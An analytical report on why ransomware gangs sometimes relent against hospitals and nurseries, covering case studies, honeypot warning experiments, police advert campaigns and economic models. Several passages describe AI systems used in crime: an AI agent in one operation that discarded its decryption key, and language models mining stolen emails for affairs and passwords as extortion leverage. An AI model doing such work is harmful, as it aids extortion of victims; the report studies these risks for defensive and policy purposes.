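The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, including 54 acute hospitals. On March 18, 2021, an employee opened a malicious Excel file, and the intruders spent eight weeks in the network before running Conti's ransomware on May 14. The HSE shut down all its systems to contain the attack. That morning 31 of the 54 hospitals cancelled some services, according to the official review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). Radiotherapy stopped at five centres.

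Conti almost certainly knew that its victim was a health service. The intruders had broken into seven hospitals' systems in the week before the attack, and had browsed folders and opened files on the HSE's computers. They later claimed they had not deliberately targeted hospitals.

Conti demanded almost $20 million. The government announced on the first day that it would not pay, and the HSE never replied to the attackers. The Irish Times' *Government insists ‘no ransom will be paid’ after getting HSE decryption tool* reports that Conti posted a small number of patient files that weekend and, on Wednesday, May 19, threatened to start selling and publishing the rest the following Monday. On Thursday it offered the decryption tool for free, along with advice on how to use it, but repeated the threat to publish the data.

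The tool was useful, but decrypting everything took months. The security company Mandiant tested it, took it apart to see how it worked and built a new version, which staff then had to load onto each device. By June 14 they had decrypted about 47% of the servers. They finished on September 21, 130 days after the attack. Even so, PwC thinks recovery would have taken considerably longer without the key, and that the HSE would probably have lost a lot of data, because it copied its backups to offline tape only periodically.

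The remaining harm was large. The Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) counts €51 million that the HSE spent in 2021 as a result of the attack, including on new equipment, and reports that some clinical data was permanently lost. By August 2022 the HSE had not told the people whose information the gang stole. CCDCOE's *Ireland’s Health Service Executive ransomware attack (2021)* cites a May 28 report by the broadcaster RTÉ that data on 520 patients was on the dark web, though Conti may have posted some or all of it before releasing the key. PwC found too little data to tell how many patients were physically harmed, partly because the pandemic was disrupting the same services.

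BBC News' *Irish cyber-attack* suggested that the gang may have given away the key because it had developed a conscience, was under pressure from the police or other hackers, or had given up because the government stayed silent. Security professionals told The Irish Times that the gang may have wanted to reduce the attention it was getting.

The timing supports the idea that Conti was under pressure. It attacked the HSE the day after DarkSide reported losing its servers and the forum XSS banned ransomware. After crippling a country's health service, Conti had good reason to worry that it would be the next target.

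The commercial explanation better fits what Conti gave away and what it kept. After the government refused to pay, the key had almost no sale value, but it was still causing trouble for the gang as long as hospitals needed it. Conti released it and kept the patient files, which might still have earned money. A sincere wish to spare patients could explain the release of the key, since locked computers endanger lives more than leaked files do. But that motive is hard to reconcile with a threat to publish those patients' records four days later, or with Conti's other attacks on healthcare. On the day Conti released the key, the FBI warned of at least 16 attacks by the gang on American healthcare and emergency-response networks, and the gang later claimed more medical victims.

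### SickKids, 2022

LockBit's ransomware hit the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto on December 18, 2022. According to *Cybersecurity incident at SickKids hospital* (2023), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the attack encrypted only a few systems, but it delayed laboratory and imaging results and made patients wait longer.

On December 31 LockBit apologised on its leak site and offered Sick Kids a free decryptor. It said the partner responsible for the attack had broken its rules and "is blocked and is no longer in our affiliate program". LockBit did not say when it had learned of the attack. Dissent (2022), in *LockBit 3.0 gives Sick Kids free decryptor*, welcomed the offer but noted that the gang had not explained why the offer took 13 days.

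The affiliate presumably knew he was attacking a children's hospital, because its web address contains the words "sick kids". The operator may not have known at first, because LockBit did little to supervise its affiliates. But the hospital had announced the incident publicly, and LockBit's staff are unlikely to have missed the news for nearly two weeks.

By then SickKids had restored many of its systems by itself. About half of its priority systems were back by December 29, according to Cyber Daily's *Cyber criminal gang apologises for ‘SickKids’ cyber attack, provides free decryptor* (2023). On January 1 SickKids put the figure at over 60% and was still having experts assess whether to use the decryptor. A decryptor becomes less valuable as the victim restores its systems without it, so LockBit gave away something it had little chance of selling.

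The apology also cost LockBit less than it cost the affiliate, who would have received most of any ransom, and it earned LockBit favourable headlines. Healthcare security experts quoted in Fox's *LockBit ransomware group 'apologizes' for children's hospital cyberattack* wondered whether the gang was acting ethically or improving its image for recruitment. Some criminals might prefer a service that seemed unlikely to provoke the police, although expelling an affiliate might also put others off.

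LockBit's rule covered this hospital, so the group may just have been enforcing it. If so, it enforced the rule selectively, since it kept naming hospitals on its leak site.

### The Kido nurseries, 2025

A new group calling itself Radiant stole pictures and private details of around 8,000 children from Kido, a nursery chain with sites in London. It took most of the data from Kido's account with Famly, an online platform for nurseries. No encryption was reported, so there was no key to return. Radiant posted some of the children's profiles on its site, added ten more a few days later and telephoned parents to make threats. It reportedly wanted about £600,000.

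Radiant already knew that the victims were children, because it was using their pictures to pressure the company. It seems to have learned later how other people felt about that. After a public outcry, it blurred the pictures but left the other data up. About a week after the first posts, it took everything down and told a reporter, "We are sorry for hurting kids."

Kido reportedly paid nothing. Radiant had bought access to the network from an initial access broker, so it probably lost money on the attack, according to BBC News' *Hackers say they have deleted children's pictures and data*. This is the only one of the four reversals in which the attackers are likely to have lost money, since Conti and LockBit gave up only money they might have made.

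Radiant claims to have deleted the data, but nobody outside the group can check. When British police took down LockBit, they found data on its servers that victims had paid the gang to delete. Anyone who visited Radiant's site could also have copied the profiles while they were up.

The security expert Jen Ellis told BBC News that the retreat was "more about pragmatism than morality" and that the criminals were protecting themselves or their brand. In Briefly's *Kido nursery hackers say they have deleted stolen data*, Rebecca Taylor of Sophos similarly says that stealing children's data "burns credibility" for a new group. Other criminals may have helped change Radiant's mind. Codekeeper's *Nursery Hackers Delete Stolen Children's Data After Criminal Community Backlash* quotes a forum post warning the group that reputation was important and that it shouldn't attack children.

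The experts are probably right that shame alone didn't make Radiant back down. It had looked at the children's faces before posting them, and relented only when strangers objected. But feeling disgusted with yourself because other people are disgusted with you is a fairly normal way for a conscience to work, and a young or inexperienced criminal may not have thought of the families as people until they appeared on the news. The evidence doesn't show how much of the change came from this kind of shame and how much from fear of the police.

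### Synnovis, where the attackers did not relent

Reversed attacks make unusually good news stories, so four of them give a misleading picture of how criminals normally behave. On June 3, 2024, the gang Qilin attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several large hospitals in London. The hospitals could not match patients' blood as quickly as usual, and the health service appealed for donors with type O blood, which doctors can give to almost anyone. Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 procedures. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* lists cancer patients who depend on transfusions among the groups at risk from such attacks.

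Qilin reportedly asked for $50 million. It told the BBC that it was sorry for the people who had suffered, but it denied blame and claimed to be taking revenge on the British government over a war it did not name. It published the stolen data less than three weeks after the attack. The trust that runs King's College Hospital later found that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's death.

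| Victim | Time until the attackers gave way | Was the attack already public? | What they gave up | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Düsseldorf | A week at most | The outage was, but probably not the hack | The key and the ransom demand | Nothing known |
| HSE | 6 days | Yes | The key | The data and the ransom demand |
| SickKids | 13 days | Yes | The key | Nothing known |
| Kido | About a week | Yes | The ransom demand | Possibly copies of the data |
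| Synnovis | Never | Yes | Nothing | The key, and the data until it was published |

The Synnovis case is hard to explain if publicity alone makes gangs back down. The attack led the national news for days, and Qilin still did not give way. One difference is that DoppelPaymer and LockBit had publicly said that they spared hospitals, and at least one Conti manager had told a colleague the same in private. Qilin, however, announced in 2024 that it would attack medical institutions. It had no promise to break, so the publicity could not make it look hypocritical or unable to control its affiliates. BlackMatter's refusal to help the Iowa grain cooperative shows that a published rule is not enough, but such a rule may give a gang that already wants to retreat a convenient way to do so.

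### What it takes to reverse an attack

Before attackers relent, someone on their side has to hear about the harm. In Düsseldorf the ransom note gave the police a way to write to the attackers, and a person read and understood the message. The HSE never wrote back, so Conti had to rely on the news and whatever it had seen in the network. The person who hears of the harm also needs the power to act. The affiliate who attacked SickKids might never have relented, but LockBit could release the decryptor without his consent.

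News takes time to reach attackers, and Neprash and colleagues found that attacks disrupt hospitals most in the first week. LockBit's offer came after that week, and Conti's came near the end of it. An attacker who stops before encrypting anything therefore spares patients far more harm than one who sends a key later.

Reversing the encryption also requires a working key. LockBit's decryptor failed for the Russian municipality of Chebarkul, and the AI agent used in the JADEPUFFER operation discarded its key, so nobody could have handed it over. No key can undo the theft of data, because an attacker can delete his own copy but not anyone else's.

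Finally, the person with the key has to be willing to hand it over. Qilin apologised for the cancelled operations but did not send Synnovis a decryptor, though it presumably could have done so on any day that June.

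## Experiments on whether warnings make human intruders hold back

When a gang backs down after a plea on behalf of patients, a police inquiry and a week of bad press, all at about the same time, outsiders can't tell which one caused it. An experiment can separate such causes by showing different messages to different intruders and changing nothing else. Criminologists have run such experiments since 2011 using honeypots, decoy computers that researchers leave open to intruders to observe them.

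### How a decoy computer records an intruder

Several of the studies used a system at the University of Maryland, which Sobesto (2015) describes in *Empirical Studies Based on Honeypots for Characterizing Attackers Behavior*. A gateway computer imitates a remote-login service. It rejects an intruder's username and password guesses until the number of guesses reaches a random limit, between 150 and 200 in the early experiments. It then accepts the latest guess and connects the intruder to a fresh virtual computer.

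The system randomly assigns that computer to show a warning or not. A hidden program logs every keystroke and its timing, and a firewall limits attacks on other people's machines. The intruder can come back for 30 days, and then the researchers wipe the computer.

These intruders, who were not ransomware gangs, broke in by guessing passwords in bulk. Sobesto found that they mainly installed simple tools for controlling the computer remotely as part of a network of hijacked machines.

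### Shorter visits, but not fewer

Maimon, Alper and colleagues ran the first two experiments, reported in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014). Intruders broke into 86 computers in the spring of 2011 and another 502 over the following winter. The warning stated that unauthorised use could bring criminal penalties, that the system monitored its users, and that the university might give evidence to the police.

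Intruders who saw the warning did not leave at once, and they came back as often as those who did not. But their visits were shorter, and on first visits the warning more than doubled the rate at which sessions ended.

Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, which means offending less, or offending more carefully, without stopping. In an earlier study of crack dealers, some sold less often to lower their odds of being caught, and some learned to recognise undercover police. The LockBit affiliate who preferred small ransoms from mid-sized companies was also offending more carefully.

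The warning had less effect on return visits to computers with fast internet connections, which are more useful for attacking other people. Intruders may have accepted more risk for a better machine, weighing danger against reward as the deterrence explanation predicts.

Later studies looked at what intruders did after they got in. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues tested a message about surveillance in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2015). The message made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits and during later visits.

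In *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017) tested whether a warning would stop intruders from exploring the computer or changing who could open its files. According to *David Maimon*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile of one of the researchers, the warning had no significant effect overall, or on exploration by intruders with administrator rights. Intruders with ordinary accounts did both less often after a warning.

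The difference matters for ransomware because an affiliate usually gains broad access rights on a network before encrypting it, and by then he resembles the intruders who ignored the warning. However, an intruder's rights probably depended on which username he had guessed, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

A shorter visit can do as much harm as a longer one. Sobesto counted the attacks that intruders launched from the honeypots against other computers, a measure closer to the harm victims care about, and concluded that deterrence did not appear to work. A surveillance message had no significant effect on the sessions overall, though it seemed to change the behaviour of intruders from a few countries. One or two such differences can arise by chance when a study tests several countries separately.

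### A polite request compared with a threat

Jones (2014), in *The Restrictive Deterrent Effect of Warning Messages*, tested whether an appeal to decency works better than a threat. The study used honeypots at a Chinese university and showed each intruder one of three messages or none:

- The legal warning from the Maryland experiments.
- A vague threat, which told the intruder that the owners had his IP address and continued, "Logout now and there will not be any consequences."
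- A friendly note from an "Over-worked admin", which congratulated the intruder on getting in and asked him not to harm the system.

Intruders who saw the friendly note were less likely to type commands, and typed fewer of them. Neither threat had a significant effect.

Howell, Maimon and colleagues (2017) analysed the same data in *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages*. Intruders typed commands in 478 of the 1,548 break-ins. There were 81 of these active sessions after the friendly note, compared with 130 to 135 in each of the other groups, which saw a threat or no message. If the four groups had similar numbers of break-ins, the note appears to have reduced active sessions by almost 40%.

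This is the most direct experimental evidence on motive, and it favours the moral explanation over deterrence. The note may have worked partly by showing that somebody had noticed the intruder, but the vague threat also showed this and had no clear effect. The result is fragile because the same person could break into several computers, so a few people's habits could account for much of the difference.

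The note was also a very mild moral appeal. It mentioned no victim except a tired administrator, and nobody's medical care depended on the computer. Someone who would never attack a hospital could use an idle university machine without feeling guilty. So we can't infer from the experiment how a ransomware affiliate would respond to a message about patients when the ransom might be worth millions.

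Howell and colleagues also tested whether the messages made intruders take more care, such as first checking who else was logged in. They compared each message with no message on twelve measures and found one significant difference in 36 comparisons, when chance alone would be expected to produce one or two. Some intruders on the Chinese network may not have been able to read the English text. Smith (2017), in *Who Are You?*, tested messages suggesting that somebody had detected the intruder, and the results did not support most of the study's predictions either.

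### Whether anybody read the warnings

A warning can only frighten or shame someone who reads it, and Vetterl (2020), in *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things*, suspected that most of the intruders were automated scripts. He repeated the original experiment for a year on the same American university's network and added a third group of computers. These showed "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler, cut to exactly the same length as the legal warning.

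Intruders broke into 410 computers and opened 3,795 sessions. The table gives the increase in the rate at which sessions ended, compared with computers that showed no message.

| | First visits | All visits |
|---|---|---|
| Legal warning, Maimon and colleagues | More than doubled | 29% |
| Legal warning, Vetterl | 16% | 38% |
| Meaningless Latin, Vetterl | 6% | 50% |

None of Vetterl's increases is statistically significant. His estimate for first visits is precise enough to make a doubling very unlikely. For all visits, his figure for the warning is higher than the original one, but his figure for meaningless text is at least as high. Something other than the threat of prosecution may therefore have ended the sessions.

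About 95% of the sessions ran commands without opening the kind of window that would display a message. The other 176 sessions came from 25 internet addresses. In a second experiment, at Cambridge, Vetterl asked everyone who logged in to type the number 5 to prove they were human. Only 99 of 78,493 logins passed.

The experiments' design favours scripts over human intruders, since few people would type 150 wrong passwords by hand. On more than a third of Vetterl's honeypots, the accepted password began with "1" or "a", which suggests that software was working through a list in alphabetical order.

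Vetterl's figures don't prove that the earlier experiments recorded almost no people, because automation may have increased between 2011 and 2018. But he cites a 2011 study that ran a honeypot for 419 days and found only 153 sessions that were probably human. Sobesto, however, recorded sessions that mixed pasted text with typing at human speed. The possibility that few sessions were human probably weakens the findings about session length more than it weakens Jones's result, which depends on typed commands, though scripts can send commands too.

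A warning can affect a program without deterring anyone. Vetterl gives the example of Mirai, malicious software that takes over internet-connected devices. After connecting, Mirai searches the device's reply for a character such as a colon or a dollar sign, which often marks where to type. If a warning contains one of these characters, Mirai may mistake it for that marker and fail to get in. Other programs read only the first part of a reply, so a long warning can keep them from finding what they are looking for. Such a program might stop because of the warning's length, regardless of what it says.

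An AI agent can understand a warning and also search it for symbols, so the reactions of Mirai or a frightened human intruder are a poor basis for predicting its own. These honeypot studies all collected their data by 2019, before such agents were in use. Vetterl's design would suit tests of AI agents, because comparing a threat, a request and meaningless text would show whether an agent responded to what the message meant. An agent would not be afraid of prison, but it might stop at a legal threat because its training discourages illegal acts, or because it reported the warning to a person who could be sent there.

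### Police adverts for people looking to buy an attack

Police have tested warnings on a more clearly human group, the customers of services that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. The services, known as booters, typically charge $10 to $20 a month, and many of their customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

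From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show adverts to young people in the UK who searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The adverts warned that the attacks were illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks on British targets with attacks on American ones. Both had grown during 2017. With each series set to 100 in June 2016, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 to −0.1 during the campaign, so growth stopped, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attacks on British targets began to grow again after August.

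British customers could still use the booters throughout the campaign, so the adverts are a better test of restraint than a takedown, which also makes attacks harder to buy. However, the figures are based on where the victims were, so they are evidence about British customers only if those customers mostly attacked British targets.

The adverts may also not have been the only deterrent. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, point out that the agency was visiting potential offenders at home during the same period, and a visit from a police officer is a much more convincing threat than an advert. A British court had also sentenced a 19-year-old over a booter called vDOS just before the campaign. Attacks on British targets fell by about 20% after that sentencing, but only for three weeks, which is too short to explain the whole flat period.

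Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated similar adverts in six other countries in 2021 and 2022. They compared attacks in each country with those in similar countries that had no campaign.

| Campaign | Estimated change in attacks | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, first | +6% | No |
| Netherlands, second | +30% | Yes |
| Denmark | −27% | No |
| Finland | +14% | No |
| Norway | −7% | No |
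| Portugal | −36% | Yes |
| Sweden | +3% | No |

Attacks fell significantly during one campaign and rose significantly during another, which is little evidence that the adverts worked. A modest effect could still be hard to detect. In one booter's records, only 48% of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands, so adverts there could have reached at most about half of the people responsible.

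The Dutch police also compared different kinds of advert. *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime* (Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, 2022) reports that people clicked more often on adverts about the social consequences of an attack, such as spoiling a game for friends, than on legal warnings. This resembles Jones's result, but clicks measure interest rather than restraint, because someone who reads that an attack is illegal can give up the idea without clicking.

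Many of these customers also wrongly believe that using a booter is legal, so an advert can change their minds just by telling them the law. Ransomware affiliates, by contrast, already know that it is a crime to encrypt a company's files and demand a million dollars.

### Takedowns of booters

Closing booters has had clearer effects than advertising against them, but the effects wear off. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booters, and Collier and colleagues found that attacks worldwide fell by about a third for ten weeks. After police took down a booter called Webstresser in April 2018, attacks fell by 21% overall for three weeks. But attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably because customers were taking revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

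In December 2022, the FBI began a much larger operation by seizing 49 web addresses belonging to the biggest booters. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Assessing the Aftermath* that it cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40%, for six weeks at most. More than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day. In May 2023, police seized another 13 addresses, with almost no measurable effect on attacks.

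Each drop came partly from customers being unable to buy from a site that was down. The National Crime Agency also tried to frighten customers by running fake booters. People who registered on them got a warning instead of an attack, and a few got a visit from the police. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post on the same research, explains that the aim was to make customers wonder whether the next booter they joined belonged to the police.

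The campaign did make some people more cautious. Vu and colleagues found that booters which returned under new addresses had lost 80 to 90% of their visitors, though some of those visitors may not have found the new address. Judging by their online discussions, customers seemed to feel less safe, and some operators left the business. The number of attacks still recovered, because enough customers and sellers were still willing to take the risk.

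## Economic models of when sparing a target pays

A customer who went back to a booter after a police takedown had presumably decided that the attack was worth the risk. A ransomware gang makes the same kind of decision with much more money at stake. In a simple model, an attack is worth making if

pR − c − qS > 0

- p is the chance that the victim pays.
- R is the ransom.
- c is what the attack costs the attacker, including access to the network, software and people's time.
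- q is the chance that the attack brings punishment.
- S is what the punishment would cost. It covers arrest, but also the loss of servers, affiliates and a brand.

The commercial explanation of restraint depends mostly on pR and c, and the deterrence explanation depends on qS. The formula has no term for conscience, though we could add guilt as a further cost. When Black Basta's leader said that no money was worth the suffering of children, he was claiming that this cost exceeded any ransom.

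### A hospital and a small clinic

The numbers in this example are illustrative, though some have a rough basis. The 20% chance of payment matches the surveys of healthcare organisations that Teichmann cites, and is close to the central estimate of 22% for all victims in the Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment (accessible version)* (2025). That estimate is only the midpoint between 11% and 33%, and the 33% figure counts British victims who engaged with the criminals, some of whom may not have paid.

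Labour is cheap. Conti's wages averaged about $1,800 a month per person, so $20,000 would pay five people for two months and leave $2,000 to buy access. The $20 million cost of punishment is a guess at what a successful service is worth to the people in it. The chances of punishment, 3% for the hospital and one in 20,000 for a clinic that never makes the news, are also guesses.

| | Hospital | Small clinic |
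|---|---|---|
| Chance of payment (p) | 20% | 20% |
| Ransom (R) | $2,500,000 | $25,000 |
| Expected payment (pR) | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of the attack (c) | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Expected punishment (qS) | $600,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected profit | −$120,000 | −$2,000 |
| Expected profit if c falls a hundredfold | −$100,200 | +$3,940 |

At the original costs, the gang spares the hospital out of fear and the clinic because it is too poor to be worth the work.

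The result for the hospital is sensitive to the assumed payment rate and chance of punishment. If 80% of hospitals pay, as the LockBit affiliate Aleks claimed, the expected payment is $2 million and the gang should attack. It should also attack if the chance of punishment is only 0.1%, roughly the most that Coveware's count of arrests in 2020 would suggest, because the expected profit would then be $460,000. The gang's decision depends on how likely it thinks punishment is, and one famous case such as Colonial Pipeline can change that belief more than years of arrest figures.

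### Cutting the cost a hundredfold

Suppose AI agents do most of the work and the labour cost c falls to a hundredth of its old level. The clinic becomes worth attacking, but the hospital's position hardly changes because its protection never depended on the cost of labour.

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest ransom that makes an attack worthwhile, (c + qS) / p. For obscure victims like the clinic, this falls from $35,000 to $5,300, so those who could pay an amount in between used to be safe and no longer are. For the hospital, it falls only from $3.1 million to $3.0 million.

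Making attacks cheaper doesn't directly lower q or S, because a cheap attack is just as illegal and disruptive as an expensive one. But q and S could change indirectly. An attacker who makes $3,940 per clinic needs to attack many of them, and a thousand would bring in almost $4 million. Meurs found that highly visible groups attracted police attention earlier, so the thousandth attack may be riskier than the first. On the other hand, if cheap tools create many more attackers and the number of police investigators doesn't grow, each attacker is less likely to be caught. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

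### Who pays when the police respond

So far the model has treated the gang as one person. In ransomware-as-a-service, the affiliate typically keeps about 80% of the ransom, but a police operation also harms the operator and all the other affiliates. Suppose the affiliate who attacks the hospital would bear $1 million of the $20 million cost of punishment, since he can move to another service, and everyone else in the service would bear the rest.

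| Attack on the hospital | Affiliate | Rest of the service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the expected payment | $400,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of the attack | −$20,000 | $0 | −$20,000 |
| Expected punishment | −$30,000 | −$570,000 | −$600,000 |
| Expected profit | +$350,000 | −$470,000 | −$120,000 |

The affiliate wants to attack even though the service as a whole loses from it. Economists call a cost that falls on other people, such as pollution, an externality. Each affiliate would like the others to leave hospitals alone so that he can safely attack one himself.

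An operator's list of forbidden targets may therefore exist to protect a brand that everyone in the service shares. This would explain why REvil began approving targets in advance after the pipeline attack, and why LockBit said it had expelled the affiliate who attacked SickKids. It also fits BlackCat's decision to allow attacks on hospitals after the FBI had ruined its brand.

Victims also pay more to a gang with a trusted brand. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) models the bargaining between a gang and a large organisation. The payoffs in the model imply that a victim whose data is worth x should pay at most βx, where β is the probability that the decryptor works. A victim with data worth $2 million should offer no more than $1 million to a gang whose decryptor works half the time.

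Making a decryptor more reliable costs money, with diminishing returns. In one model's example, spending 2% of the value of the victim's files produces a decryptor that works 50% of the time. By the same formula, a decryptor that works 90% of the time requires spending 18% of the files' value. A large service can spread that cost over many victims.

Someone working alone with an AI agent has no operator to forbid a target and no shared brand to protect. He also keeps the whole ransom. If the attack costs him $200 and he would bear the same $1 million in punishment as the affiliate, he can expect to make about $470,000 from the hospital.

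He may be less trusted than an established gang, so victims may pay him less often. But even if only 5% paid, he would expect to make about $95,000. Fear of prison could still stop him, since $1 million is a low value to place on years of freedom. At the original 20% payment rate, he would have to value avoiding punishment at about $16.7 million for sparing the hospital to make sense. The result also depends on q. A lone attacker has no colleagues to leak his messages, but he may be less skilled at hiding.

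### Why most possible attacks never happen

Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) presented what they call the first game-theoretic model of ransomware in *On the Economics of Ransomware*. The attacker's payoff is the ransom multiplied by the number of victims who pay, minus the cost of the attacks and the one-off cost of developing the ransomware. Victims decide in advance how much effort to put into backups. A victim pays only if the ransom is no more than the value of the data it would otherwise lose, and doubling its backup effort halves that value.

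More effort by the attacker brings in more victims, but with diminishing returns, because organisations take precautions as they hear about the attacks. If the expected income doesn't cover the costs, the attacker doesn't attack.

The attacker in this model asks every victim for the same ransom, which can protect the poorer ones. Suppose he could break into 100 clinics that would each pay up to $10,000 and 20 hospitals that would each pay up to $100,000. A ransom of $10,000 would bring in $1.2 million from both groups, while a ransom of $100,000 would bring in $2 million from the hospitals alone. He should therefore ask for $100,000, which leaves him no reason to attack the clinics. If he could set a separate ransom for each victim, he would attack both groups and make $3 million.

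Laszka and colleagues also found that organisations that coordinate their spending on backups can make ransomware unprofitable enough to deter attackers. One hospital's backups could then help protect another. This works less well when the gang also threatens to publish stolen data.

To price each victim separately, an attacker has to find out what each one would pay for, which often costs too much. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why most possible attacks never happen. An attack on many people has to be profitable on average, and it can be unprofitable overall even when some of the victims are very lucrative.

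If one clinic in 200 has a document that its owner would pay $40,000 to keep secret, the average clinic is worth $200 to a blackmailer. He loses $300 per clinic if a person has to spend $500 worth of time searching each clinic's files, but makes $195 if software can do the search for $5.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that language models will make this kind of search profitable. Until now, attackers have had to choose between studying one valuable target in depth and doing the same crude thing to everyone. Ransomware suits the broad approach because almost everyone wants their files back. But many people have something on their computers that they would pay more to keep private.

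They tested this on half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone the employee was writing to. It correctly identified one man who was having an affair with a coworker. Searching the whole archive this way would cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee.

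A conventional tool found about 300 passwords for $1.50, but slightly over 30% of what it flagged was wrong. A language model found more than 600 for roughly $60 to $100, with under 5% wrong. GPT-4o mini, one of the cheap models in the study, cost less than a hundredth of what the original GPT-4 did at launch and was better at finding passwords. A hundredfold fall in c is therefore realistic for reading stolen files, though breaking into a network did not necessarily become cheaper at the same rate.

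Some of the searches were still a waste of money. Carlini and colleagues ran a model over a million images from the web at about a cent each and found 12 that contained real, sensitive financial information, so each of those 12 cost more than $800 to find. The models they used are now old, so the same searches are probably cheaper or more accurate today.

They also point out that attackers can tolerate mistakes. If a model gets one attempt in ten wrong, the attacker loses only a tenth of the income. This works against restraint, because an attacker whose model misclassifies a hospice as a hotel loses nothing unless somebody punishes him.

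Both models leave out punishment. Their attackers spare only unprofitable victims, so the models can't explain why a gang would refuse to attack a rich Russian company.

### The objection that gangs already have enough victims

In *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 RUSI commentary, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that cheaper attacks would change much less than this. Security is so poor worldwide that gangs already have an effectively unlimited supply of potential victims, so finding more, for example with AI tools that discover software flaws, doesn't remove any constraint on the business. They cite Cl0p, which had trouble managing the victims of its MOVEit campaign.

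They also argue that criminals rarely innovate for its own sake. If phishing emails work, criminals keep sending them. They change their methods when a new one makes more money or the old one stops paying.

The history of ransomware supports this. Its rise in the late 2010s relied on techniques that banking malware had used for nearly a decade, but gangs changed how they ran the business. They targeted organisations instead of individuals, divided the work among specialists, collected payment in cryptocurrency and built brands that victims would recognise. On this view, gangs will not widely adopt AI agents unless their present methods become much less profitable.

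The formula supports part of the argument. For the hospital, c was only 4% of the expected payment, so a gang that already attacks large organisations gains little from reducing c. A gang also doesn't attack every profitable target. If a team can handle ten victims a month and has plenty of companies worth $100,000 each, it will never attack a clinic worth $3,940. The formula omits this limit on people's time, so it overstates how quickly gangs would start attacking small victims.

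But the Cl0p example also suggests that automation could matter after the data is stolen, which is when Cl0p struggled to deal with more than a thousand victims. Contacting victims, reading their files and bargaining with them is mostly office work, which language models do well. If agents take over that work, a gang no longer has to choose between the clinic and the larger company.

Lyne and MacColl, writing for RUSI, partly accept this. They see little evidence so far that AI is easing the organisational limits on gangs, but write that nobody should dismiss the idea. They expect AI to matter first in the use of stolen data, because gangs have lacked the staff and the English to search what they take. They cite a report that the group FulcrumSec used a language model to look for leverage in a victim's data during negotiations.

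The condition they set for innovation may also be closer to being met than they suggest. TRM Labs' figures for 2025 imply that ransom payments per leak-site listing fell by about 30%. A gang that earns less per victim has a reason to take on more victims or to press each one harder for money.

Their argument also applies better to established gangs than to newcomers. In October 2025, Axios' *AI ransomware attacks are coming* reported that most gangs had little incentive to adopt AI while cheaper tactics worked so well. But in the same article, Rafe Pilling of Sophos predicted that the next generation would start out with AI, try to automate everything, and be worse at ransomware at first.

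By July 2026, the barriers had begun to fall, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*. Conor Sherman of the security company Sysdig, which sells protection against such attacks, said that attackers were trying targets they would once have skipped. The early cases contained basic mistakes. Still, a person who previously could not carry out an attack gains far more from a fall in c than Cl0p does.

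RUSI's objection is therefore convincing about how quickly existing gangs change, but it is less reassuring about people whom brands and operators have never restrained.

### Bans on paying ransoms

A government can't easily raise c for a criminal abroad, but it can try to lower p by forbidding victims to pay. On December 3, 2026, the British government announced that it would ban payments by the public sector, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical national infrastructure such as power stations. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the measures will go into the National Security Bill, so the ban is not yet law. The announcement gives no start date or penalty. The government also promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves.

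Medium and large organisations would also have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026). The government seems to have dropped an earlier plan to make other victims tell officials before paying, so that officials could block some payments.

In the model, a ban on payments can deter an affiliate when an operator's rule might not. Suppose the ban stops nine in ten payments, so that p falls from 20% to 2%. The affiliate's expected profit of $350,000 from attacking the hospital then becomes a loss of $10,000. However, if c also falls a hundredfold, he would expect to make $9,800, and someone working alone would expect to make $19,800. As attacks get cheaper, fewer victims have to break the law by paying for an attack to be worthwhile.

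The ban may also change p less than this for public hospitals, because existing British policy already forbids using central government money for ransoms and the Home Office assumed in its calculations that public bodies cannot pay. The ban would matter more for private infrastructure companies. *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy* (MacColl, Mott and Ellis, 2025) reports on a workshop where 38 people, mostly from industry, discussed the proposals. Some expected large private companies to try to pay through foreign offices or subsidiaries.

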